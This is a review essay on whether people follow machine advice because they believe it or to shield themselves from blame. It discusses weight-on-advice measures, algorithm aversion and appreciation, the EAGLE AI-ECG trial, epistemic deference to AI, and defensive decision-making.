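# Why people accept machine advice: belief in the advice or protection from blame

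## How advice taking is measured, and the two explanations for it

Advice taking is using somebody else's opinion when making a decision. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, define advice as any opinion or information that an advisor shares with a decision-maker about a specific decision problem. They had human advisors in mind, but their definition also fits a program that estimates a risk or suggests a medical test. The decision-maker still makes the final choice, and people often change that choice after a machine makes a recommendation. They may do so because they believe the machine, or because following it makes a bad outcome less their fault. These different motives very often lead to the same act.

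### A scan that the software suggested

One example is EAGLE, a trial the Mayo Clinic ran in the American Midwest in 2019 and 2020. Its main report, *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), describes 120 primary care teams, some of which saw the results of an AI program while the others worked as usual. The program checks an ordinary electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a low ejection fraction, which means that the heart pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. The condition is treatable, but doctors often miss it because many patients feel fine. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* (Barry, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports that after a positive result, the doctor got an email suggesting an echocardiogram,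 an ultrasound scan of the heart. If the doctor neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for refusing, more emails followed.

A doctor who receives such an email about a patient without symptoms might order the scan because the doctor now thinks the patient's heart may be weak. Or the doctor might think the alert is probably wrong, but not want to be the person who ignored a written warning. In focus groups after the trial, Barry and colleagues heard remarks that fit each explanation. One clinician who was glad of the notification said, "I woulda missed it." Another imagined a patient asking, "if you're such a great clinician, how could you miss this?" We can't tell from either remark why the clinician ordered any particular scan.

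Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, pooled EAGLE with two later trials, 37,467 participants in all, and found 36% more new diagnoses where clinicians saw the AI result. In the two trials where doctors decided whether to order a scan, the share of patients sent for one barely differed between the groups, so the alerts probably affected which patients got a scan more than how many did. These results are good evidence that doctors used the advice, but they don't show why.

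### The judge-advisor system

Psychologists study advice under tighter control with an experiment called the judge-advisor system. (The "judge" in the name is the decision-maker, not a judge in a court.) Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical version with 30 students and fifteen questions about the dates of historical events. It went like this:

1. The student answers every question alone. One question asked when the Suez Canal first opened, and the sample answer is 1905.
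2. The questions come round again. The screen now shows the student's own first estimate next to the estimate of an advisor, here 1830. The computer drew each piece of advice at random from the answers of 50 earlier participants.
3. The student gives a final estimate, which may be the old one, the advisor's, or anything else.
4. The experimenter pays a small bonus for each final estimate that beats the average accuracy. Nobody sees the correct answers along the way.

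The first estimate is what makes the design useful. Without it, a researcher who sees a final answer close to the advice can't tell whether the advice moved the student or the student already thought so. With it, the researcher can compute the weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

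Suppose the first estimate is 100, the advice is 140 and the final estimate is 116. The decision-maker moved 16 of the 40 points between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 16/40 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the decision-maker ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. The final estimate is also a weighted average of the advice and the first estimate: 0.4 × 140 + 0.6 × 100 = 116.

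The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. It falls below 0 if the decision-maker moves away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it, although Yaniv found that the final estimate was between the first estimate and the advice in over 95% of cases. The formula also requires numerical estimates. A doctor either orders a scan or doesn't, so a study of such choices has to count how many people switch.

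An average weight can also hide differences in how people use advice. A group average of 0.4 could come from everybody moving two fifths of the way towards the advice, or from 60% of people ignoring it and 40% copying it. Yaniv's data fit the second pattern at least partly, since 58% of the weights were 0.3 or lower, 22% were 0.7 or higher, and only 20% lay in between. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) model advice taking as a two-stage process in which a person may decline the advice, adopt it outright, or compromise, and the size of the weight needs explaining only when the person compromises.

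### Why the estimate moved

The more serious gap, for the question of motive, is that the weight measures how far an estimate moved and leaves out the reason. Consider the weight of 0.4 again. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, work out how much weight advice deserves when both people make independent, unbiased errors. Call the variance of the decision-maker's errors *V*<sub>own</sub> and that of the advisor's *V*<sub>adv</sub>. Then the most accurate final estimate gives the advice a weight of

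*V*<sub>own</sub> / (*V*<sub>own</sub> + *V*<sub>adv</sub>)

The right weight on the advice is 0.75 if the decision-maker's error variance is three times the advisor's, and 0.5 if the two are equal. A weight of 0.4 is right if the advisor's error variance is 1.5 times the decision-maker's. So someone who moves from 100 to 116 could be correctly weighting the advice of an advisor they consider decent but a bit less accurate than themselves.

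A ratio of 0.4 could also come from a person who barely believes the advisor. An analyst's private best guess might go from 100 to 104 after the advice, but the analyst might write down 116 because the boss has seen the advisor's number and will ask about any large gap.

Yaniv's students had little reason to behave like that analyst, because they typed their answers into a computer in private, earned money for accuracy and never had to justify anything. Kämmer and colleagues reviewed 143 studies and found that laboratory research usually works this way, with anonymous advisors, no organisational role, no shared past or future, and at most a small payment at stake. These conditions remove most of what a person might want protection from, so such experiments are reasonably suited to studying belief in the advice but poorly suited to measuring how much self-protection adds in a hospital or a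 bank.

### Egocentric discounting

In these private experiments people usually move too little toward the advice, giving their own estimate more weight than its accuracy warrants. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, built their account of advice taking around this tendency, which is called egocentric discounting. In the Suez question, the correct answer was 1869. A student who moved halfway from 1905 to 1830 would have answered 1867.5, an error of 1.5 years, while one who moved only a quarter of the way would have been about 17 years out.

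The definition of discounting refers to accuracy, so a low weight alone doesn't show it. An expert may be right to give a novice's opinion a weight of 0.1. Researchers therefore need a benchmark, which is usually 0.5 when nothing suggests that either party knows more. Yaniv's students and their advisors came from the same population and made errors of similar size, yet the students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27. Yaniv also used the true answers to calculate the best weight for each question, and these weights averaged 0.44. His explanation is that people can recall the reasons behind their own estimate but can't see the reasons behind the advisor's.

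The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* does not treat people's reluctance to take advice as a mistake. It grants that participants would earn more by taking more advice, but points out that they also have to live outside the laboratory, where trusting others too much can end very badly. This seems right as an explanation of the reluctance, but it doesn't make participants' estimates in the laboratory any more accurate.

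Discounting also makes it harder to identify people's motives, because fear of blame can improve accuracy. Somebody who would give advice a weight of 0.27, when 0.44 would be best, becomes more accurate if fear of blame raises that weight to 0.4. Better decisions after advice are therefore weak evidence that people followed it because they believed it.

### Prediction and recommendation

When people estimate dates, the advice and the answer are both dates. The advice in EAGLE had two parts, a prediction of how likely an outcome was and a recommendation about what to do. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, a later analysis of the trial, describes clinicians receiving both the probability of a low ejection fraction and a recommendation on ordering the scan. The trial's designers, Yao, McCoy and colleagues (2019),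 called the sheet an "action recommendation report" in *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening*.

Moving from the prediction to the recommendation takes a value judgment. By Ahmed and colleagues' figures, only about one in five of the EAGLE patients who had a scan after a positive result had the condition. Whether that rate justifies a scan depends on how bad a missed case is and what the scan costs, which one clinician in the focus groups put at several thousand dollars. So a doctor can accept the prediction but decline the recommendation, for instance because the patient's cancer treatment comes first, or doubt the prediction and order the scan anyway.

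The difference between a probability and a recommendation may also affect blame. A doctor given only a probability of 20% has to choose the threshold for acting. A recommendation already includes a threshold, and anyone who reads the file later can check whether the doctor followed the recommendation.

### What "accepting advice" can mean

"The doctor accepted the advice" can describe three separate things.

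- **A changed belief.** The doctor now thinks a weak heart is more likely than before. A researcher could find out by asking for a probability before and after the alert.
- **A changed choice.** The doctor orders a scan that they would not otherwise have ordered. EAGLE could detect this across groups, because some teams never saw the AI result.
- **A later claim about responsibility.** After a complaint, the doctor says that the software recommended the scan, or that it raised no alarm.

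Each can occur without the others. The third is the most likely to mislead researchers, because a doctor who would have ordered the scan anyway can still point to the software afterwards. An excuse offered after a bad outcome therefore doesn't show that the person made the decision in order to have one.

### Kinds of responsibility and accountability

"Responsibility" needs the same treatment, because advice could reduce one form of it and leave another untouched.

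Legal liability is the narrowest form of blame. In both the United States and Germany, a malpractice claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a causal link from the breach to the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). AI advice mostly affects whether there was a breach, which depends on what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the circumstances. A doctor may hope that following the hospital's own system will look reasonable, but the law does not guarantee that it will. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, a clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for rejecting a correct one. The review also reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has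 received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

Blame by others includes more than legal liability. Patients, colleagues and employers can hold a mistake against a doctor without a lawsuit, and they need not follow the courts' rules.

Felt responsibility is a person's own sense of having caused the harm. It includes anticipated regret, the self-blame a person expects to feel after a bad outcome, whether or not anyone else knows about the choice. Felt responsibility can therefore affect choices even when people make them alone in a laboratory cubicle.

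The three can differ. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* described a colleague who trusts the machine and loses a patient to suicide: "It's still the psychiatrist's fault." A doctor who holds that view expects no legal protection from the software, but might still expect to feel less troubled after following its advice. Another doctor might count on legal protection that no court would grant. The protection people expect explains their behaviour better than the protection they would actually get.

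Accountability, which is easy to confuse with these ideas, is the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) describe two main types in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. Outcome accountability means answering for the result, such as whether a doctor missed a case of heart failure, while process accountability means answering for how the decision was made, such as whether the doctor read the alert, examined the patient and weighed the cost. To create process accountability, Hoffmann and colleagues had people estimate how toxic pictured insects were and, on randomly chosen trials, explain the estimate well enough for a stranger to reproduce it.

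Most real workplaces mix the two types of accountability, as Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) note in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. In EAGLE, process accountability was one-sided. Doctors who declined the scan got emails until they explained why, but those who ordered it did not have to explain.

### The two explanations

In **epistemic deference**, the decision-maker treats the advice as evidence of what is true or best, and adjusts their judgment towards it according to how reliable they think the advisor is. If they came to think the advisor was useless, they would stop following the advice, regardless of who was watching.

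In **responsibility shifting**, the decision-maker follows the advice because doing so lowers the blame, liability or regret they expect if things go wrong. Following the advice may reduce the blame for an error (cover), or going against it may increase the blame (a deviation penalty). Neither requires the decision-maker to think the advice is right.

The idea that people take advice to protect themselves from blame is older than AI. The subtitle of Harvey and Fischer's *Taking Advice* (1997), a study of human advisors, includes "sharing responsibility". The two explanations are not fully independent. Yaniv remarks that even people who seek advice for the sake of appearances may rely on a belief that consulting others improves decisions. Advice presumably protects people from blame best when somebody, even if only the patient or the employer, thinks the advisor is good.

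Either motive, or both together, can lead a doctor to order the same scan, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a scan takes 10 units of money and trouble, and a missed case brings 100 units of harm to the patient, which the doctor cares about, plus some amount of blame. The doctor orders the scan when the chance of disease, multiplied by the sum of harm and blame, exceeds 10.

| Situation | Chance the doctor believes | Blame for a miss | Expected loss without a scan | Orders it? |
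|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 2% | 50 | 3 | No |
| Alert changes only the belief | 20% | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| Alert changes only the blame | 2% | 500 | 12 | Yes |
| Alert changes both a little | 5% | 150 | 12.5 | Yes |

In the last row, neither change alone would have been enough. Raising only the chance gives an expected loss of 7.5, and raising only the blame gives 5. The doctor would have skipped the scan if either motive had been missing, so neither can be singled out as the real one.

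## The case that people accept advice because they believe it

The simplest explanation for why someone changes a decision after receiving advice is that the advice changed their mind. In the strongest form of this view, people treat advice like any other evidence. They judge how reliable the advisor is, compare that with how much they know themselves, and adjust their decision accordingly. They may misjudge both, because the view only requires that they weigh the advice by how accurate they believe the advisor and their own judgment to be.

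If people accept advice because they believe it, they should give more weight to advisors who seem better, and more weight to any advisor when they are unsure of their own answer. Whether they will later be asked to explain themselves should make no difference. Researchers have tested the effects of advisor quality and uncertainty many times, but they have rarely varied whether people will have to explain themselves.

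### The best weight on advice

A perfectly rational believer would choose the weight that makes the final estimate most accurate. Bednarik and Schultze's formula for that weight follows from a little algebra. As before, the decision-maker and the advisor make independent, unbiased errors with variances *V*<sub>own</sub> and *V*<sub>adv</sub>. If the final estimate gives the advice a weight of *w*, its error is *w* times the advisor's error plus (1 − *w*) times the decision-maker's own error. The variance of that final error is

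*w*²*V*<sub>adv</sub> + (1 − *w*)²*V*<sub>own</sub>

The variance is smallest where its derivative with respect to *w* is zero:

2*wV*<sub>adv</sub> − 2(1 − *w*)*V*<sub>own</sub> = 0

Solving for *w* gives the formula:

*w* = *V*<sub>own</sub> / (*V*<sub>own</sub> + *V*<sub>adv</sub>)

Say the decision-maker's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the advisor's have one of 10. The variances are 400 and 100, so the best weight on the advice is 400/500 = 0.8. Other weights do worse:

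| What the decision-maker does | Weight on advice | Standard deviation of the final error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advice | 0 | 20 |
| Averages the two estimates | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Uses the best weight | 0.8 | 8.9 |
| Copies the advice | 1 | 10 |

Copying a much better advisor's estimate is more accurate than averaging it equally with one's own, but giving one's own estimate a fifth of the weight is more accurate still, because the two errors partly cancel.

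The two errors cancel less when both parties rely on the same information. If *C* is the covariance of the errors, the best weight on the advice becomes (*V*<sub>own</sub> − *C*) / (*V*<sub>own</sub> + *V*<sub>adv</sub> − 2*C*). With a correlation of 0.5 in the example above, *C* is 100 and the best weight is 300/300 = 1, so the decision-maker should simply copy the advice. If the decision-maker had the smaller errors instead, the same correlation would lower the best weight from 0.2 to 0. The best weight therefore depends on both how accurate the advisor is and how much the advisor knows that the decision-maker doesn't. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) make this added information one of the two main forces that determine whether AI assistance helps or harms a decision. Economists call it correlation neglect when people overlook the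 information they share with an advisor.

### Better advisors and harder questions

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence that people respond to the quality of an advisor. It combined 346 effect sizes from judge-advisor experiments, covering 129 independent datasets and 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality.

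These cues about quality were the only factor that still predicted the overall weight once the model included the other promising candidates. Bailey and colleagues also tested the decision-maker's age, gender, culture and confidence, whether the participants were students, and whether the question had an objective answer. The experimental features they tested were the true accuracy of the advice, rewards for accuracy, the form of payment, the number of advisors, and whether people could decline to see the advice. They did not test accountability as a moderator.

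This supports the belief view, with some reservations. Most of the comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways. The final model left out the true accuracy of the advice because the researchers could establish it for only 35% of the effect sizes. The result therefore shows that people respond to apparent quality, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they can detect real quality. The belief view also doesn't straightforwardly predict one finding. When people had no indication of how good the advisor was, they moved 55% of the way toward the advice on subjective or uncertain questions but only 35% on objective ones. They may have felt less sure of themselves on the subjective questions, which would fit the view, but Bailey and colleagues think a wish for social harmony may also contribute.

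*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) tests the effect of uncertainty more cleanly. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw advice, and could then revise their estimates. On the harder photographs they were less accurate and less confident, and in the first experiment their weight on the advice was about 0.15 higher. The formula also implies more weight on advice for harder questions, because they raise *V*<sub>own</sub>.

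### Advice from algorithms

Psychologists long assumed that people distrust algorithms, a tendency they call algorithm aversion. The best-known evidence came from experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it, even over a worse human forecaster. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked whether people also discount algorithms before seeing them fail.

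In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. The number was the average of earlier participants' guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The gap was similar for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and for guesses about whom a stranger would find attractive (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the attraction result, most expected the opposite.

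Both groups saw the same number, so anchoring, the tendency to move toward any figure one is shown, can't explain the difference between them. Participants also rated how likely their estimate was to be within ten pounds of the truth. The average rating rose from 71 to 80 after the algorithm's advice and from 71 to 75 after the human advice. The group that moved further also gained more confidence, which is what one would expect if their beliefs had changed, since someone who writes down a number only to be safe has no reason to feel surer of it.

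The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Bogert and colleagues also found that people gave more weight to algorithms than to the average guess of a crowd, especially for hard photographs. But when the researchers supplied advice that was double the true number, the weight on the algorithm fell by more than 0.14 and the weight on the crowd by 0.11. People seem to have checked the advice against what they could see, and to have expected more from the algorithm.

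All of these algorithms were simple or existed only as a label. Research from 2025 and 2026 covers a much wider range of systems and suggests that people probably have no general preference for or against AI. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people modestly preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the answer to an individual. In all other cases they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. People favour AI for forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects from two decades of consumer research and found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, which they say depends strongly on context and is changing fast.

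The role of capability supports the belief view, since people should prefer whichever source they think is better at the task. The need for a tailored answer could also reflect belief, if people doubt that a machine will notice what is unusual about them. But coders rated how capable AI seemed in each study, so the meta-analysis doesn't show that the participants who doubted the AI were the ones who avoided it.

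Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, tried to separate belief from dislike directly. In this model, from the University of Cyprus, a person judges a piece of work after seeing who or what produced it. The gap between the person's ratings of human and machine work is

(weight on prior beliefs) × (believed human ability − believed machine ability) + (dislike of machines − dislike of humans)

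People rely less on their prior beliefs as the quality of the work becomes easier to see. If they rate machines lower because they think machines do worse work, the gap in ratings should disappear once the quality is clear. Any gap that remains must come from a dislike of machines.

To test this, Antoniou had 349 people in the United Kingdom judge whether answers to five economics questions were correct, paying 50 pence for each right verdict. Some questions had clear mathematical answers and others called for judgment. Participants were told that economists had written the answers, that AI chatbots had, or nothing about the source. They accepted the answers about equally often under the human and AI labels, for both kinds of question, so there was no aversion to explain and the experiment couldn't tell belief from dislike. It also asked people to mark somebody else's answer, which is a bit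 different from changing one's own. The reasoning is still useful because it shows how researchers can detect a belief by changing what people know about quality.

### The same weight for every case

A person who weighs advice by its reliability should give it less weight when they know something the advisor doesn't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people are bad at this. Their participants could see an algorithm's predictions while forecasting demand for 20 products. They sometimes had valuable information that the algorithm lacked, but they tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's using the same weights every time. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

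In an invented example, the forecaster's errors for an ordinary product have a standard deviation of 20 and the algorithm's have one of 10, so the best weight on the algorithm is 0.8. For a product with a big promotion that the forecaster knows about but that isn't in the algorithm's data, the standard deviations might be 5 for the forecaster and 40 for the algorithm, and the best weight falls to about 0.02. Someone who uses a weight of 0.6 for every product follows the algorithm too little for ordinary products and far too much for the promoted one.

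A forecaster using a crude rule of thumb about whom to believe would handle the promoted product the same way as one hiding behind the software, so an employer who looked only at that product could not tell which explanation was right. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed participants which factors the algorithm took into account, and prediction error fell by 25%. This suggests that participants had not understood the algorithm well, because people who followed it to protect themselves from blame would have had little reason to act differently after learning what went into it.

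### Whether an expert's view should replace one's own reasons

As long as the errors are independent, the formula leaves some weight on one's own estimate, however good the advisor is. Some philosophers think this is the wrong way to treat an expert. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) describes the position of Linda Zagzebski, who adapted it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. For Zagzebski, an authority's word is a *preemptive* reason, one that replaces a person's other reasons instead of being added to them. For example, a driver who is running late but stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows about being late, but doesn't weigh that when deciding to stop.

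Raz's main argument is that if an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do, I can match its record only by following it every time. If I form my own opinion first and then give the authority's view some extra weight, I'll sometimes still side with myself, and in those cases I'll be wrong as often as before. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People bet on green about 75% of the time, and if they spread those bets at random, they are right only 62.5% of the time.

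Raz's argument works for some questions and fails for others. Suppose an expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and I do so 70% of the time, independently. When we disagree, the expert is right in about 79% of cases, so I should always side with the expert, whether I replace my own reasons with the expert's view or add that view to them. For numerical estimates, the two approaches give different results. In the table above, the errors have a standard deviation of 10 for someone who copies the advisor and 8.9 for someone who combines the advice with their own estimate. The argument assumes that no other relevant information is available, but an independent estimate is relevant information.

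The two accounts also give different levels of confidence on the yes-or-no question. Adding up the evidence makes me about 95% sure when the expert and I agree and 79% sure when we don't, whereas replacement leaves me 90% sure either way. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) raises a similar objection, arguing that replacement gives especially problematic results when the two parties already agree or hold their beliefs in degrees.

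Lackey objects more broadly that replacement would make the beliefs of somebody raised among white supremacists rational if they sincerely judged the group's teachings to be the best guide to the truth. And if a trusted pastor says that women are morally inferior to men, a listener who has set aside all other evidence has no grounds for rejecting the claim. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisors, whose word is evidence for the listener to weigh. Lackey's earlier article, *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), rejects any fixed policy, including always adding.

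Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, brings the dispute to machines. Lange thinks some AI systems already qualify as epistemic authorities, because reliability matters more than having beliefs or intentions. But replacement looks even riskier with a machine than with a human expert. Users may assume that such an accurate system has already considered whatever they know, and the system shows no hesitation that might warn them otherwise. So Lange wants users to add an AI's output to their own reasons. In practice they should defer by default, but hold back in any of these situations:

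- The question lies outside the area where somebody has validated the system.
- There are signs of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

The last exception is the one participants in the demand-forecasting experiment handled badly. Where no exception applies, the user defers, so to an observer Lange's rule would often look the same as replacement.

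If the accounts are read as predictions about behaviour, they imply different weights. Someone who replaces their own reasons with a recognised authority's advice gives that advice a weight of 1, however confident they were beforehand. Someone who adds the advice to their own reasons usually gives it a weight between 0 and 1, and a lower one if they were confident to begin with. The average weight of 48% for high-quality advisors suggests that people add the advice, but it could also come from nearly half of people copying the advice while the rest ignore it. Experiments on students can't settle the philosophers' disagreement, because it is about what people ought to do.

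In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people three AI advisors on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the family. One advisor recommended the option that fitted the participant's values, for reasons the participant would share. Another recommended the same option for reasons the participant would care less about. The third advisor argued from the participant's own values for the opposite option, and was the most popular, with 40% of choices. People who only wanted somebody to endorse their decision would have chosen one of the other two. The dilemmas were imaginary, though, and the preference weakened when participants considered giving the advisors actual tasks.

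### Why people underweight good advice

The main difficulty for the belief view is that people don't follow good advice enough. We can see how large the problem is by running the formula backwards. A weight of *w* is right if the advisor's error variance is (1 − *w*)/*w* times one's own. The average of 37% for a neutral advisor would be right if the advisor's error variance were 1.7 times the decision-maker's. The average of 48% for a high-quality advisor implies a ratio of 1.1. Taken literally, people treat somebody they have just heard is an expert as slightly less accurate than themselves. (The calculation is crude, because an average weight lumps together people who behave very differently.)

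One reply, from Yaniv, is that people can recall the reasons for their own estimate but can't see the advisor's. On this account, they discount advice because they have less evidence for it, which is an epistemic reason even if discounting makes their estimates less accurate. Bailey and colleagues support this explanation with evidence that people take more advice when they say they know little about a subject, though they also cite a study that goes against it.

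The other reply is that people are overconfident, and it now has better evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people online to classify statements as true or false, sometimes with the help of an AI's probability that the statement was true. The probabilities were well calibrated, so anyone who followed a 95% prediction would have been right about 95% of the time. When the AI was confident, participants did significantly worse than they would have done by following it.

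Participants may have given the AI's predictions too little weight because they trusted the AI too little or because they trusted themselves too much. To find out which, Agarwal and colleagues had the same participants work both with and without the predictions, and used the two sets of answers to estimate how they combined their own information with the AI's. Participants responded to the AI about as strongly as they should have but far too strongly to their own information, so nearly all of the underweighting came from overconfidence. The method assumes that everyone combines information by the same rule, which is surely not quite true.

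This result disagrees with an earlier one. *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a working paper on radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignored the correlation between the two. Agarwal and colleagues read their study as evidence of too little confidence in the AI. Radiologists are trained experts, whereas the fact-checkers were ordinary people recruited online, so both findings may be right for their own groups.

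If overconfidence is the cause, underweighting is much weaker evidence against the belief view. The fact-checkers believed the AI roughly as much as the evidence warranted and acted on that belief, but they overestimated their own judgement. This kind of explanation could make the belief view impossible to refute, since one can always invent a belief that would justify a given weight. The fact-checking study mostly avoids this problem, because the researchers estimated from behaviour how much people relied on each source instead of assuming it. Responsibility shifting doesn't explain low weights any better, since people who want protection from blame should usually give the advice more weight.

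Underweighting advice also loses more accuracy as AI improves. The fact-checkers worked with GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues then estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best division of labour between humans and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. For a task like this, the best weight on the advice is close to 1, and the philosophical choice between replacing and adding makes little practical difference.

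### Experiments without accountability

Like most laboratory research on advice, these studies generally held nobody to account, so they couldn't have detected people using advice to shift responsibility. Logg and colleagues entered people who guessed accurately in a raffle for ten dollars. In 111 of the 129 samples that Bailey and colleagues pooled, participants dealt with their advisors through a computer. Belief is clearly enough to move people's estimates when accuracy is all they have to gain. But these results would be the same even if doctors or loan officers strongly wanted protection from blame.

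Anticipated regret may still play a part, since participants who overrule the algorithm and miss the bonus can blame only themselves. It would lead them to give the advice more weight without believing it more, which would look like deference in an experiment that records only the two estimates and the advice.

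## The case that people accept advice to protect themselves from blame

Participants in advice experiments rarely have to answer for their decisions, but doctors, loan officers and civil servants usually do. If a decision turns out badly, they may have to explain it, and following the software's recommendation tends to be easier to defend than overriding it. According to the responsibility-shifting explanation, people anticipate this and accept the advice to protect themselves from blame.

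People need not be cynical to accept advice as protection from blame, and in a close case even a small change in the blame they expect may decide whether they accept it. If people do accept advice for this reason, they will sometimes follow advice they consider no better than their own judgment, and more readily when others will find out what they chose. They will also place little value on an advisor who can't share the responsibility. Someone who cares only about getting the answer right has no reason to do any of these things.

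### Blame avoidance in politics and management

Much of the theory comes from political science. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Weaver called this the voters' "negativity bias". If a policy helps one group and hurts another by the same amount, the politician behind it can expect to lose more support than they gain. So politicians blame others, leave unpopular decisions to someone else, and switch to popular positions. They also give up discretion, even when they could have earned credit by using it well.

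Giving up discretion is the blame-avoidance strategy closest to taking advice. An official who always follows the recommendation of a formula or an expert panel can never do better than it, but can't be accused of bad personal judgment. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), building on Weaver, describe officeholders in general as avoiding blame to protect their goals in public life.

Deflecting blame doesn't always work. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) reports survey experiments in which elected executives who accepted blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because they looked like better leaders. This isn't much of a problem for the theory that people accept advice to protect themselves from blame, since people act on the protection they expect, even if they don't get it.

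Management researchers call the equivalent behaviour defensive decision-making. In *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) define a defensive decision as one in which a manager thinks one option is best for the organisation but deliberately chooses another because it is safer for the manager. In their opening example, a manager who has already decided what to do hires a consulting firm anyway, so that there will be somebody else to blame if the plan fails.

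Artinger and colleagues asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. About 80% of the managers admitted to at least one such decision, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive. Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their team treated failure as something to learn from (a correlation of −0.31).

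Artinger and colleagues think these figures are too low, because people tend to underreport such behaviour. They may be right, but they also told managers that decisions in organisations are "frequently" defensive before asking about their own, which could have pushed the figures up. Few of the decisions managers described had much to do with advice. About 35% of the examples involved avoiding a conflict, like keeping on a senior colleague who was harming the team, and 19% involved giving in to superiors. The survey is good evidence that people knowingly choose second-best options to protect themselves, but it doesn't show how often they use an advisor to do it.

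The survey was also correlational, but a later experiment supports a causal link. In *Coping with uncertainty* (2025), 315 managers in a large organisation responded to a scenario. They made more defensive decisions when the scenario combined a team in which people did not feel safe with a leader who lacked authenticity. Changing only one of the two made less difference, since an authentic leader made up for the lack of safety.

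### Choices made for other people

In 2016, Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham studied the question in laboratory experiments on delegation, in which a person hands the whole choice to somebody else. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes one experiment in which participants imagined that they or their boss needed a hotel for a business trip. They could pick the hotel or leave the choice to an office manager. More left it to the manager when the room was for the boss, especially when the options were unappealing two-star hotels rather than luxurious five-star ones. Across several kinds of decision, including business decisions and ordering meals, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice for somebody else as one for themselves.

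Someone who trusts the office manager's judgment might behave similarly. People know their own taste in hotels better than their boss's, so they have more to gain from a second opinion when they book for the boss. But this doesn't explain very well why the quality of the hotels matters so much.

In another experiment, participants booked from a set of unappealing hotels for themselves, for a boss who would know who had made the choice, or for a boss who wouldn't. They delegated more when the boss would know, which suggests that they wanted to avoid the boss's blame. But they also delegated more for a boss who wouldn't know than for themselves. Steffel (2016) concludes in *With great power, comes great responsibility* that the prospect of feeling responsible for somebody else's bad outcome is enough to make many people delegate. Blame from others and felt responsibility therefore seem to have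 separate effects, and hiding a person's identity removes only the blame from others.

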